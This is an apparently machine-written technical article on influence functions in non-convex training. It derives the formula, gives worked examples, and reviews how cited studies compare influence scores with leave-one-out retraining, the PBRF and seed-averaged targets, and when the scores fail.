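# Influence Functions in Non-Convex Training: How Accurate the Curvature Approximations Are and When the Scores Fail

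## What an influence score estimates and where curvature enters

An influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if one of its training examples carried less weight or were missing. Hampel introduced the idea in 1974 in robust statistics, the study of how strongly an estimate depends on individual data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning and used it to find mislabelled data and trace wrong predictions to the examples behind them. Researchers have since applied it to language models with 50 billion parameters, as *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) notes. The formula depends on the curvature of the training loss, which for neural networks is too large to compute in full and often lacks the properties the theory requires.

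### From retraining to a derivative

Suppose a classifier mislabels a photograph and its developer suspects that one training image is responsible. The direct test, called leave-one-out retraining, is to delete the image, retrain the model and compare the two outputs. Testing every example this way takes one training run per example, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call infeasible for large language models. An influence function avoids these runs by using derivatives of the already trained model to estimate each example's effect.

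Some definitions first. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the training examples and let $\theta$ be the vector of the model's $d$ parameters. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction on $z$ gets worse. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta),\qquad \theta^\star=\arg\min_\theta J(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ is the vector of first derivatives, which give the slope of the loss in each parameter and are all zero at a minimum. The Hessian $H=\nabla^2J(\theta^\star)$ is the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the parameters move. An eigenvector $v$ of $H$ is a direction that $H$ only rescales, $Hv=\mu v$, and the eigenvalue $\mu$ is the curvature along it. The curvature is large across a narrow valley, close to zero along a flat floor, and negative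 where the surface bends downwards. A smooth loss is convex if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at any $\theta$. It is strongly convex if every eigenvalue stays above some fixed positive number everywhere, and it then has exactly one minimum. Logistic regression with a squared penalty on the parameters is the usual example of a strongly convex loss.

Deleting an example is an abrupt change, so the derivation makes it gradual. Take a small amount $\epsilon$ off the weight of example $z$ and minimise again:

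$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)-\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives back $\theta^\star$, and $\epsilon=1/n$ removes $z$ completely. Whatever the value of $\epsilon$, the gradient at the new minimum is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))-\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Because this holds for every small $\epsilon$, the left-hand side does not change with $\epsilon$, and its derivative is zero as well. Differentiating and then setting $\epsilon=0$ leaves

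$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}-\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

The implicit function theorem justifies the step: if $H$ is invertible, $\theta(\epsilon)$ is a smooth function near zero and has this derivative.

Most users care about an output and not about the parameters themselves. Let $f(\theta)$ be the output of interest on some query, for instance the loss on a test image. The chain rule carries the parameter change over to it:

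$$\mathcal I(z)=\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

The predicted change in $f$ on removing $z$ is $\mathcal I(z)/n$.

Sign conventions differ between papers, and mixing them up reverses the conclusions. With the sign used here and $f$ equal to the query loss, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example helps. Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to adding weight, which flips the sign, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Many implementations also drop the factor $1/n$, which does not change rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale the gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones do not dominate. This changes the rankings, and the resulting scores no longer predict a change in loss.

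The role of curvature is easier to see with the score written out along the unit-length eigenvectors $v_k$ of the Hessian:

$$\mathcal I(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{(v_k^\top\nabla f)\,(v_k^\top\nabla L(z))}{\mu_k}.$$

Removing an example leaves the gradients of the other examples unbalanced, so the parameters shift, and they shift furthest in directions where the remaining loss curves least. Given equal gradients, a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 contributes a thousand times as much to the score as one with eigenvalue 1. An absolute error in a small eigenvalue therefore changes the score far more than the same error in a large one.

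Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian when computing influence scores for a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the test image's label came out as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a non-negative inner product. With the inverse Hessian restored, many images that shared the test image's label turned out to be harmful.

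### The mean of ten values

Estimating a mean is an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose ten numbers have mean 2 and one of them is 11. We fit a single parameter $\theta$ with the loss $L(x,\theta)=\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. The average loss is smallest at the mean, so $\theta^\star=2$.

Removing the 11 leaves nine numbers that sum to $20-11=9$, so the new mean is 1 and the true shift is $-1.0$. For the influence estimate, the gradient of the removed value's loss is $\theta^\star-x=2-11=-9$. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every value, so $H=1$. The predicted shift is

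$$\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L=\frac{1}{10}\cdot1\cdot(-9)=-0.9.$$

The estimate has the right sign but falls a tenth short, even though the problem is convex, because $H$ still includes the curvature that the removed value contributed. Without that value, the objective has second derivative $9/10$, and dividing by it gives $-0.9/0.9=-1.0$, the exact answer. This corrected calculation is a single Newton step, which moves to the minimum of the quadratic approximation of the new objective. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, point out that the Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic.

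For a mean, the relative error is $1/n$, which quickly becomes negligible as $n$ grows. The error shrinks more slowly when there are many parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins analysed logistic regression on Gaussian data with $d$ well below $\sqrt n$. When one randomly chosen example is removed, the typical gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step scales as $d^{3/2}/n^2$, up to logarithmic factors, while the Newton step's error scales as $d/n^2$. The Newton step's accuracy advantage therefore grows with the number of parameters. It is still rarely used in large applications because it needs a new inverse matrix for every removal, whereas the influence function uses the same inverse for all of them.

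Approximating the query loss as linear adds further error. Let $f$ be the squared loss on a test value of 5, $f(\theta)=\tfrac12(5-\theta)^2$. Its gradient at $\theta^\star=2$ is $-3$, so the predicted change on removing the 11 is $(-3)(-0.9)=2.7$. The loss actually rises by 3.5, from 4.5 to 8. Underestimating the parameter shift accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 difference, and the linear approximation accounts for the other 0.5.

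### Three assumptions and how networks break them

The derivation requires the loss to have a single minimum, the estimate to be exactly at that minimum, and the Hessian to be invertible. The mean meets all three conditions, but neural networks may not meet any of them.

The derivation assumes a unique minimum, but a network with more parameters than training examples has many. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains that the one training reaches depends on where it started. The derivation also assumes that training reached that minimum, but developers often stop earlier to save compute or avoid overfitting. Finally, it assumes an invertible Hessian, but the loss surfaces of deep networks have flat directions, where the Hessian has eigenvalues of zero. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025)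 gives this as the theoretical reason the classical formula breaks down.

Each failure affects a different step of the derivation. With several minima, $\theta(\epsilon)$ is not a well-defined function, because "the parameters without this example" could mean any of them. If training stopped early, the gradient was never zero, and part of the change on retraining comes from the extra training. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) rederives the formula without assuming a zero gradient and finds an additional term, the example's own Hessian times the distance the parameters would still move if training continued. Standard implementations omit this term on the argument that it is small near a minimum.

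A zero eigenvalue puts a zero in the denominator of the sum above. A negative eigenvalue is easier to miss because the formula still returns a number. But the loss can then decrease further from the current parameters, and the contribution along that direction has the opposite sign from the one it would have with a positive eigenvalue of the same magnitude. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues for common losses, and to add a small positive constant, the damping, to its diagonal.

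Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, count five problematic assumptions instead of three and judge that most can be dealt with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the unmodified formula as performing poorly in practice.

### The size of the matrix

Even for a network that met all three assumptions, the size of the Hessian would be a practical problem. A model with $d$ parameters has a $d\times d$ Hessian. A logistic regression with 7,840 parameters has a Hessian with about 61 million entries, which take up about 250 megabytes at four bytes each. The language models that Sindlinger and colleagues tested have on the order of $10^8$ parameters, so their Hessians have on the order of $10^{16}$ entries and take up about 40 petabytes. Building the matrix takes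 on the order of $nd^2$ operations, and inverting it takes on the order of $d^3$ more.

However, computing the score requires only the product of the inverse with one gradient, $s=H^{-1}\nabla f(\theta^\star)$, a vector of length $d$ called the inverse-Hessian-vector product, or iHVP. Koh and Liang compute $s$ once per query and then take its inner product with the gradient of each training example, so each additional example requires one more gradient. They also rely on an older result in automatic differentiation, that a program can multiply a Hessian by a vector without forming the matrix, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Using these products to compute the product with the *inverse* is the computationally demanding step, and nearly every method for computing influence scores approximates that inverse product in a different way.

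### Two yardsticks: leave-one-out and the linear datamodeling score

Approximations need something to measure them against. For a single example the natural reference is the leave-one-out change,

$$\Delta_{\text{LOO}}(z)=f(\theta^\star_{-z})-f(\theta^\star),$$

where $\theta^\star_{-z}$ are the parameters after training without $z$. An evaluation computes this for a sample of training examples and plots it against $\mathcal I(z)/n$.

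Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a measure that removes many examples at once, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of it, and train a model on each. Let $\tau_i$ be the score of example $i$, signed so that a positive value means that *including* the example raises $f$ (the opposite of the removal sign above). The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of its members, and the LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between actual and predicted outputs:

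$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(\theta^\star(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

The result lies between -1 and 1, and an evaluation averages it over many queries. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 trained models give a stable estimate in practice. Taking the sum assumes additivity, meaning that a group's effect is the total of its members' effects. Influence functions already make this assumption because they are first-order approximations.

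The LDS is a rank correlation, so it ignores scale. In the example with ten numbers, the influence scores for subsets of five predict exactly half the true shift in the mean, but they rank all the subsets correctly, so the LDS is 1. That is good enough for choosing which examples to inspect, but someone who needs to know how much the loss would change has to check the magnitudes separately.

### Koh and Liang's validation on MNIST

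Koh and Liang provided the first evidence that the formula carries over to neural networks by comparing it with leave-one-out retraining on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They began with a convex model, the 7,840-parameter logistic regression, trained on 55,000 images. They picked a test image the model had misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

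They then trained a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST training images. After 500,000 iterations it had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

That figure did much to establish influence functions in deep learning, but the test was less demanding than it sounds. The network had fewer parameters than training images, unlike most networks since. The comparison covered only the examples with the largest predicted effects, and a Pearson correlation, like a rank correlation, does not detect a consistent error of scale. Most important, after removing each image, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch, so the network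 had little chance of reaching a different minimum. The correlation of 0.86 is evidence of how this network changes when training continues without an image, but it does not establish how a network retrained from scratch would have turned out.

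## Deciding what the score should predict

A score is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a stated target. Koh and Liang's scores might have matched poorly if they had retrained from scratch, but their correlation of 0.86 would still be correct for the retraining they did. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) defines an example's influence as the expected change in a chosen behaviour under a specified intervention, including how the altered model is produced. Two exact rankings can therefore disagree if they refer to different interventions. If two methods with the same target disagree, at least one contains an approximation error, but the disagreement does not show which.

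Five targets are in use:

- Retraining from scratch, or a cold start: train a new network without the example.
- Retraining from the current solution, or a warm start: keep the trained parameters and continue training without the example.
- The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF): remove the example while keeping the parameters and the other predictions close to those of the trained model.
- The average or the whole distribution over random seeds: compare many networks trained with the example to many trained without it.
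- One particular run: repeat the original run with the same initialisation and the same batches, leaving out only the example.

A linear model with two weights shows how retraining from scratch (a cold start) can differ from continuing from the trained weights (a warm start). Example A has input $(1,0)$, example B has input $(0,1)$, and both have target 1. With a squared loss, training from $(0,0)$ reaches $(1,1)$ and fits both examples exactly. If we remove B and retrain from scratch, the second weight stays at 0, so the prediction on B's input falls from 1 to 0. If we instead continue from $(1,1)$, nothing changes, because A's loss is already zero. The influence score also predicts no change, since B's gradient at $(1,1)$ is zero, so it matches the warm start but misses the cold-start drop entirely. The same problem arises for any example that a network fits perfectly under a squared loss,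 because the example's gradient, and therefore its score, is zero.

### Tests against a warm start

Much of the scepticism about influence functions in deep learning goes back to Basu, Pope and Feizi's *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), which compared scores with warm-start retraining on progressively larger networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network with one hidden layer of five units. At that size they could invert the exact Hessian, so a poor approximation of the inverse could not explain any mismatch. They trained for 60,000 full-batch steps, removed one training point at a time from the top sixth, and trained for another 7,500 steps. The query was the test point with the highest loss.

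With weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.51, and the Hessian was singular, which required adding damping of 0.001. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell as layers were added, considerably by eight layers, while the largest Hessian eigenvalue grew. Replacing the exact inverse with a stochastic approximation made only a marginal difference at this scale.

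Their next test used almost the same small convolutional network and MNIST subset as Koh and Liang's. With weight decay, the scores of the 100 most influential training images agreed well with retraining, but the agreement was much worse for 100 images around the 30th percentile of the score distribution. Even among the most influential images, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test point. A validation that covers only the top-ranked examples for one test point can therefore make the scores look more reliable than they are.

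For larger image classifiers, Basu and colleagues took the 40 most influential training images for each of two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. The table gives Spearman correlations for models trained with weight decay unless otherwise noted. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no decay |
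|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The MNIST columns support the claim that larger and deeper networks give worse scores. The CIFAR-10 columns support it less clearly, because VGG13 does nearly as well there as LeNet. For VGG13 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the scores match better without weight decay, so weight decay does not always help. Each entry is also based on a single query.

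On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a ResNet-50, the correlations for two random queries were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues retrained for two epochs after each removal. As a control, they also trained the original model for two more epochs with nothing removed, and the loss on one query fell by 0.679 while the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one image out of 1.2 million could hardly change the loss enough to stand out against these shifts. The low correlations may reflect bad scores, but the retraining results were too noisy to tell.

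### Objections to how the tests were built

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times from different random initialisations. Using an analysis of variance, they found no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation, and they attributed the earlier trend to a lack of statistical testing.

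Unlike the original, their replication computed influence for the last layer only and retrained only that layer after each removal, which weakens this conclusion. With the earlier layers frozen, fitting the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a logistic regression, which is convex however deep the network is, so an effect of depth that comes from non-convexity would be hard to see. Epifano and colleagues also found a sharp decline on the larger datasets, where a small fully connected network on MNIST reached a significant correlation but LeNet and VGG13 did not.

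Their objections to the validation procedure do not depend on the dispute over depth. They show two cases with the same Spearman correlation of about 0.85. On Iris, the predicted and actual changes agree once rescaled, but on MNIST they differ widely. During warm-start retraining, the query loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the network had left the minimum at which the score was computed. They conclude that the published tests do not establish that the scores are inaccurate, and they concede that they could not determine where the procedure fails. That is a fair reading of the ImageNet result, but it is not a reason to trust the scores.

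### Five parts of the gap

Bae and colleagues split the difference between an influence score and the result of retraining into parts. They built a sequence of training problems that begins with retraining from a cold start and ends with the influence estimate, changing one thing at each step. The distance between the solutions before and after each change measures how much that change contributes to the difference.

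The warm-start gap is the distance between the parameters reached by retraining from the original initialisation and those reached by retraining from the trained parameters. It is zero for a strongly convex loss, because both runs reach the same minimum. When the loss has many minima, the two runs can end far apart, as in the two-weight model. Basu and colleagues defended using warm-start retraining as their reference by reporting that both kinds of retraining gave similar parameters and correlations. Bae and colleagues measured large warm-start gaps on most of their networks, so that defence does not hold in general.

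The proximity gap arises because damping changes what the score predicts. Adding $\lambda I$ to the curvature matrix is equivalent to adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^\star\rVert^2$ to the training loss, so a damped score describes a model whose training loss penalizes moving away from its current parameters.

When the original run stopped early, retraining adds extra training, and the non-convergence gap is the effect of that addition. Basu and colleagues' ImageNet control shows this effect directly. The extra training is a nuisance for someone who wants to know what the example did, and Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than leave-one-out retraining in this respect.

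The remaining two parts are ordinary approximation errors. Linearisation error comes from replacing the response to a removal with its first-order approximation. Solver error comes from approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product, in these experiments with an iterative algorithm called LiSSA.

### The PBRF

The PBRF is the target that remains after accepting the warm start, the damping penalty and the unfinished training. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, let $y_i(\theta)$ be the network's output on training input $i$, and write the loss as $\ell(y,t_i)$, where $t_i$ is the correct answer. The PBRF is

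$$r(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(y_i(\theta),y_i(\theta^s)\big)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

with $\epsilon=1/n$ for a full removal. The first term uses the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss exceeds its own tangent at the current prediction $y_i^s=y_i(\theta^s)$:

$$D_i(y,y_i^s)=\ell(y,t_i)-\ell(y_i^s,t_i)-\nabla_y\ell(y_i^s,t_i)^\top(y-y_i^s).$$

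If the loss is convex in the outputs, $D_i$ is never negative and is zero when the prediction has not changed. For a squared loss, it is $\tfrac12(y-y_i^s)^2$. Minimizing the first term is like training the network on its own current predictions instead of the true labels, so $\theta^s$ is optimal for this term even if training stopped early. The second term raises the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were.

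Replacing the network with its linear approximation and the loss with its quadratic approximation turns this into a problem with an exact solution:

$$\theta^s+\epsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s),$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This is the damped influence estimate that people compute in practice, so only linearisation and solver error separate the estimate from the PBRF.

Suppose that training on the ten numbers with mean 2 stopped at $\theta^s=1.5$. Removing the 11 and training to the end takes the parameter to 1, a warm-start change of $-0.5$. Training to the end on all ten numbers would have taken it to 2, so the removal itself accounts for a shift of $-1.0$. The influence estimate is $\tfrac1{10}(1.5-11)=-0.95$. The PBRF without damping minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-1.5)^2-\tfrac1{10}\cdot\tfrac12(11-\theta)^2$, which gives a shift of about $-1.06$. The estimate is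 nearly twice the warm-start change but only about a tenth smaller than the PBRF shift.

The value of $-1.0$ in this example comes from what Bae and colleagues call two-stage retraining, which continues training once with the full data and once without the example, then takes the difference. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and retraining was 0.21 with an ordinary warm start and 0.73 with the two-stage version. The correlation with the PBRF was 0.98. Validation by continued training should include the full-data run, since it removes an error unrelated to the score.

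### How large the parts are

For each model, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and solved every problem in the chain. They measured each part as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. The table shows some of the results. FashionMNIST contains clothing images, and Penn Treebank is a text corpus. Output scales differ between models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

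| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
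| Two-layer Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For logistic regression there is no gap to explain, as the theory predicts. In the neural networks, differences between targets account for nearly all of the gap. AlexNet's proximity gap is smaller than its solver error, and its warm-start gap is by far its largest part. The Transformer, which trained for only ten epochs, has the largest linearisation and solver errors in the table, though each is still far smaller than its other three parts. The five numbers in a row add up to an upper bound on the total distance, because shifts in different directions can partly cancel.

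Bae and colleagues then varied one setting at a time on a fully connected network. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Weight decay reduced all five parts, and greater width reduced the linearisation error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth. Removing many examples at once increased the linearisation error sharply and widened the warm-start gap.

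The correlations show the same pattern. Across five architectures on MNIST, the Spearman correlation between the predicted changes in test loss and those from cold-start retraining ranged from -0.08 to 0.12. It ranged from -0.51 to 0.58 for warm-start retraining and from 0.52 to 0.99 for the PBRF. The warm-start correlations are lower than many that Basu and colleagues obtained, probably in part because Bae and colleagues removed random examples, which usually have small effects, whereas Basu and colleagues removed the most influential ones.

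### When a match to the PBRF is enough

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are accurate rather than fragile, but that they estimate a different quantity from the one usually assumed. Their usefulness therefore depends on which quantity the user wants to predict.

The PBRF is a useful target for anyone developing or debugging a method because it is well defined, needs no special training regime, and isolates the errors that a better solver or a less crude linearisation could fix. It also appears to be enough for finding bad labels. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in a subset of MNIST and ranked all images by self-influence, the predicted effect of removing an image on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with an expected 20% for a random selection, and influence functions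 did similarly well. A mislabelled image stands out because the current model has difficulty fitting it, so finding it does not depend on retraining from scratch.

For a developer deciding whether to drop a data source before training the next version of a model from scratch, the relevant evidence is the cold-start correlation, which was close to zero in these experiments. A correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF does not make the scores any better at predicting the effect of that retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues raise the same concern about language models, where the fixes that make the curvature matrix positive definite move the target away from the leave-one-out effect that users assume the scores estimate.

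The match also depends on the damping value $\lambda$, which the user chooses and which is part of the PBRF's definition. As $\lambda$ grows, the PBRF and the influence estimate both approach the same small step, $\epsilon\nabla L(z)/\lambda$. Sufficiently heavy damping can therefore make the agreement almost perfect while removing all curvature information from the score. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, heavier damping reduced linearisation and solver error but widened the proximity gap. Agreement with the PBRF shows that the computation worked, but users still have to decide whether they care about a model held that close to its current state.

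### Noise between training runs

Near-zero correlations with retraining may also be due to noise in the retrained models. Training the same network twice on the same data, with a different initialisation or batch order, gives different parameters and losses. If that variation exceeds the effect of removing one example, even a perfectly accurate score will correlate poorly with a single retraining.

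Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the size of this noise. They used 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 500 from CIFAR-10, few enough that they could remove each one in turn. They trained a two-layer convolutional network ten times with and without each image, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. For each pair of training and test images, they tested whether the change in loss differed from zero. A large p-value means noise could easily have produced the observed change.

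When the initialisation varied, the average p-value of the leave-one-out effect was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When only the batch order varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the initialisation contributes more of the noise. Model size also matters. With varying batch order on MNIST, the average rose to 0.370 for a three-layer network and to 0.786 for a vision Transformer with a comparable number of trainable parameters. These p-values probably understate the problem, because the test treats all 2,500 differences between 50 checkpoints with the image and 50 without it as independent, although each set of 50 comes from only ten runs.

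Nguyen and colleagues also found that the average scores of the methods they tested, including influence functions, did not correlate with the average leave-one-out effect. The averages in that experiment were still quite noisy, so this is weak evidence against the scores. They recommend relying on attribution only for pairs whose effect is consistent across runs, which were rare but appeared in most of their experiments. Identifying these pairs takes repeated training, which influence functions were supposed to avoid. A stable score does not show that the effect is stable. On MNIST, a method that compares only the directions of two gradients gave an average p-value of 0.003, while the true effect had 0.331.

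Measuring the effect of removing a single example accurately can take hundreds of training runs. If removal changes the average loss by $\delta$, and the loss varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, then with $m$ runs with the example and $m$ without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. For $\delta$ to be twice the standard error, $m$ must be $8\sigma^2/\delta^2$. If the noise is ten times the effect, $m$ is 800, for a total of 1,600 runs. Removing a group of examples produces a larger effect, which takes fewer runs to measure. This is one advantage of the subsets in the LDS, although the linear approximation is less accurate for groups than for single examples.

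### Predicting a distribution

Averaging over seeds removes the variation between training runs, whereas *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) makes that variation part of what the score should predict. Training on a dataset produces a distribution of models, and removing an example changes that distribution. The paper defines an example's distributional influence as the difference between the distributions of a chosen model output with and without that example in the training set. The user decides how to measure the difference, for instance by the change in mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

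The choice of what the score should predict can change which example counts as most influential. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more across separately trained models. A ranking by mean influence would miss this second point. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance of an output, and the variance fell when they retrained without those examples.

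They interpret the LDS as a test of mean influence and disagree that poor leave-one-out correlations show influence functions to be broken. In their account, the method should match the distribution of retrained models, and a single removal changes that distribution too little to detect with a handful of runs. This explains why some tests were uninformative, but it does not show that the scores would have passed a better test.

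Another way to avoid the problem is to fix the random seed. If the initialisation and all batches stay the same, the outcome of removing training data is deterministic, and its derivative is well defined for that run. MAGIC computes this derivative by differentiating through the entire training run. The result applies to the model trained with that seed and may not hold for a model trained with another.

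### Influence functions as a limit of training

The usual derivation needs a unique minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reach the same formula by a different route, which starts from training itself and does not assume convexity. The idea is easiest to see for gradient descent on the full dataset. Take weight $\epsilon$ off example $z$, so that each step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\big(\nabla J(\theta_t)-\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\big),$$

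where $\eta$ is the step size. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$. It starts at zero, and differentiating the update gives

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\eta\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. Following this derivative through the steps is called unrolled differentiation. Once the parameters have settled, $r$ stops changing when $Hr=\nabla L(z)$, that is, when $r=H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. This is the influence formula, and it applies to whichever local minimum the run happened to reach. With random batches, each step uses the batch's Hessian, and the last term appears only when $z$ is in the batch.

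For stochastic gradient descent with independently drawn batches, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the derivative converges to the influence formula, up to a component in the flat directions of the loss. The proof requires the following:

- The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the example's loss are bounded and change smoothly.
- The step sizes shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
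- The parameters and the derivative $r_t$ stay bounded during training.
- At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in a direction where the Hessian is zero.
- The non-zero eigenvalues at the minima stay above some fixed positive number.
- Close to the minima, continuous gradient descent converges quickly enough, and at a uniform rate.

They single out the last condition as the most technically meaningful. All of these conditions are much weaker than strong convexity, but they exclude much ordinary practice. A constant learning rate violates the step-size condition, and the theorem does not cover optimisers such as Adam. The theorem also concerns the undamped Hessian, so it does not directly justify the damped Gauss-Newton version that most implementations use.

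The theorem covers only runs that converge to a local minimum, and near a saddle point, where some directions curve downwards, the derivative diverges. In flat directions it leaves a component that depends on the history of the run and that the influence formula ignores. The third omission is finite training time, which a calculation with a constant Hessian and a fixed step size makes concrete. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$, where the example's gradient has component $g$, the derivative after $T$ steps is

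$$r_T=\frac{1-(1-\eta\mu)^T}{\mu}\,g.$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $T=1000$, the result for $\mu=1$ is practically $g$, which matches the influence formula. For $\mu=0.001$ the result is about $10g$, but the formula gives $1000g$. For $\mu=-0.001$ it is again about $10g$, but the formula gives $-1000g$, which is a hundred times too large and has the wrong sign. Undamped influence functions therefore describe training that has run long enough for even the shallowest directions to converge, and few networks train for that long.

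The experiments supporting the theorem are encouraging but small. On a regression task predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the predictions of unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training, and it was higher for smaller step sizes. The gradient of the output had almost no component in the flat directions, so ignoring them lost little accuracy on this task. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second justification, which models the trained parameters as random draws that concentrate on the lowest-loss solutions. In that limit, shifting each draw by its influence estimate is approximately the best way to imitate training without the example, but the proof assumes that the example's loss is the same at all of those solutions.

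### Matching the target to the question

The choice of target should come before any choice of curvature matrix or solver, because it determines which comparison counts as evidence.

| Target | Questions it suits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Should this data go into the next model? How would the model have turned out without it? | One retraining per side is usually too noisy to show the effect of a single example |
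| Retraining from the current solution | What happens if training continues without this example? | Includes the effect of extra training unless a full-data run is subtracted |
| PBRF | Which examples does the current model depend on? Which labels look wrong? Does the solver work? | Depends on the damping value and need not predict retraining |
| Average over seeds | What does this example usually do to models trained this way? | Requires many runs and misses changes in spread |
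| Distribution over seeds | Does this example make the outcome of training more or less predictable? | Requires even more runs, and the result depends on how the user measures the difference |
| One particular run | Why did this model, with this seed and batch order, turn out as it did? | May not carry over to another seed |

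## Choosing between the full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix

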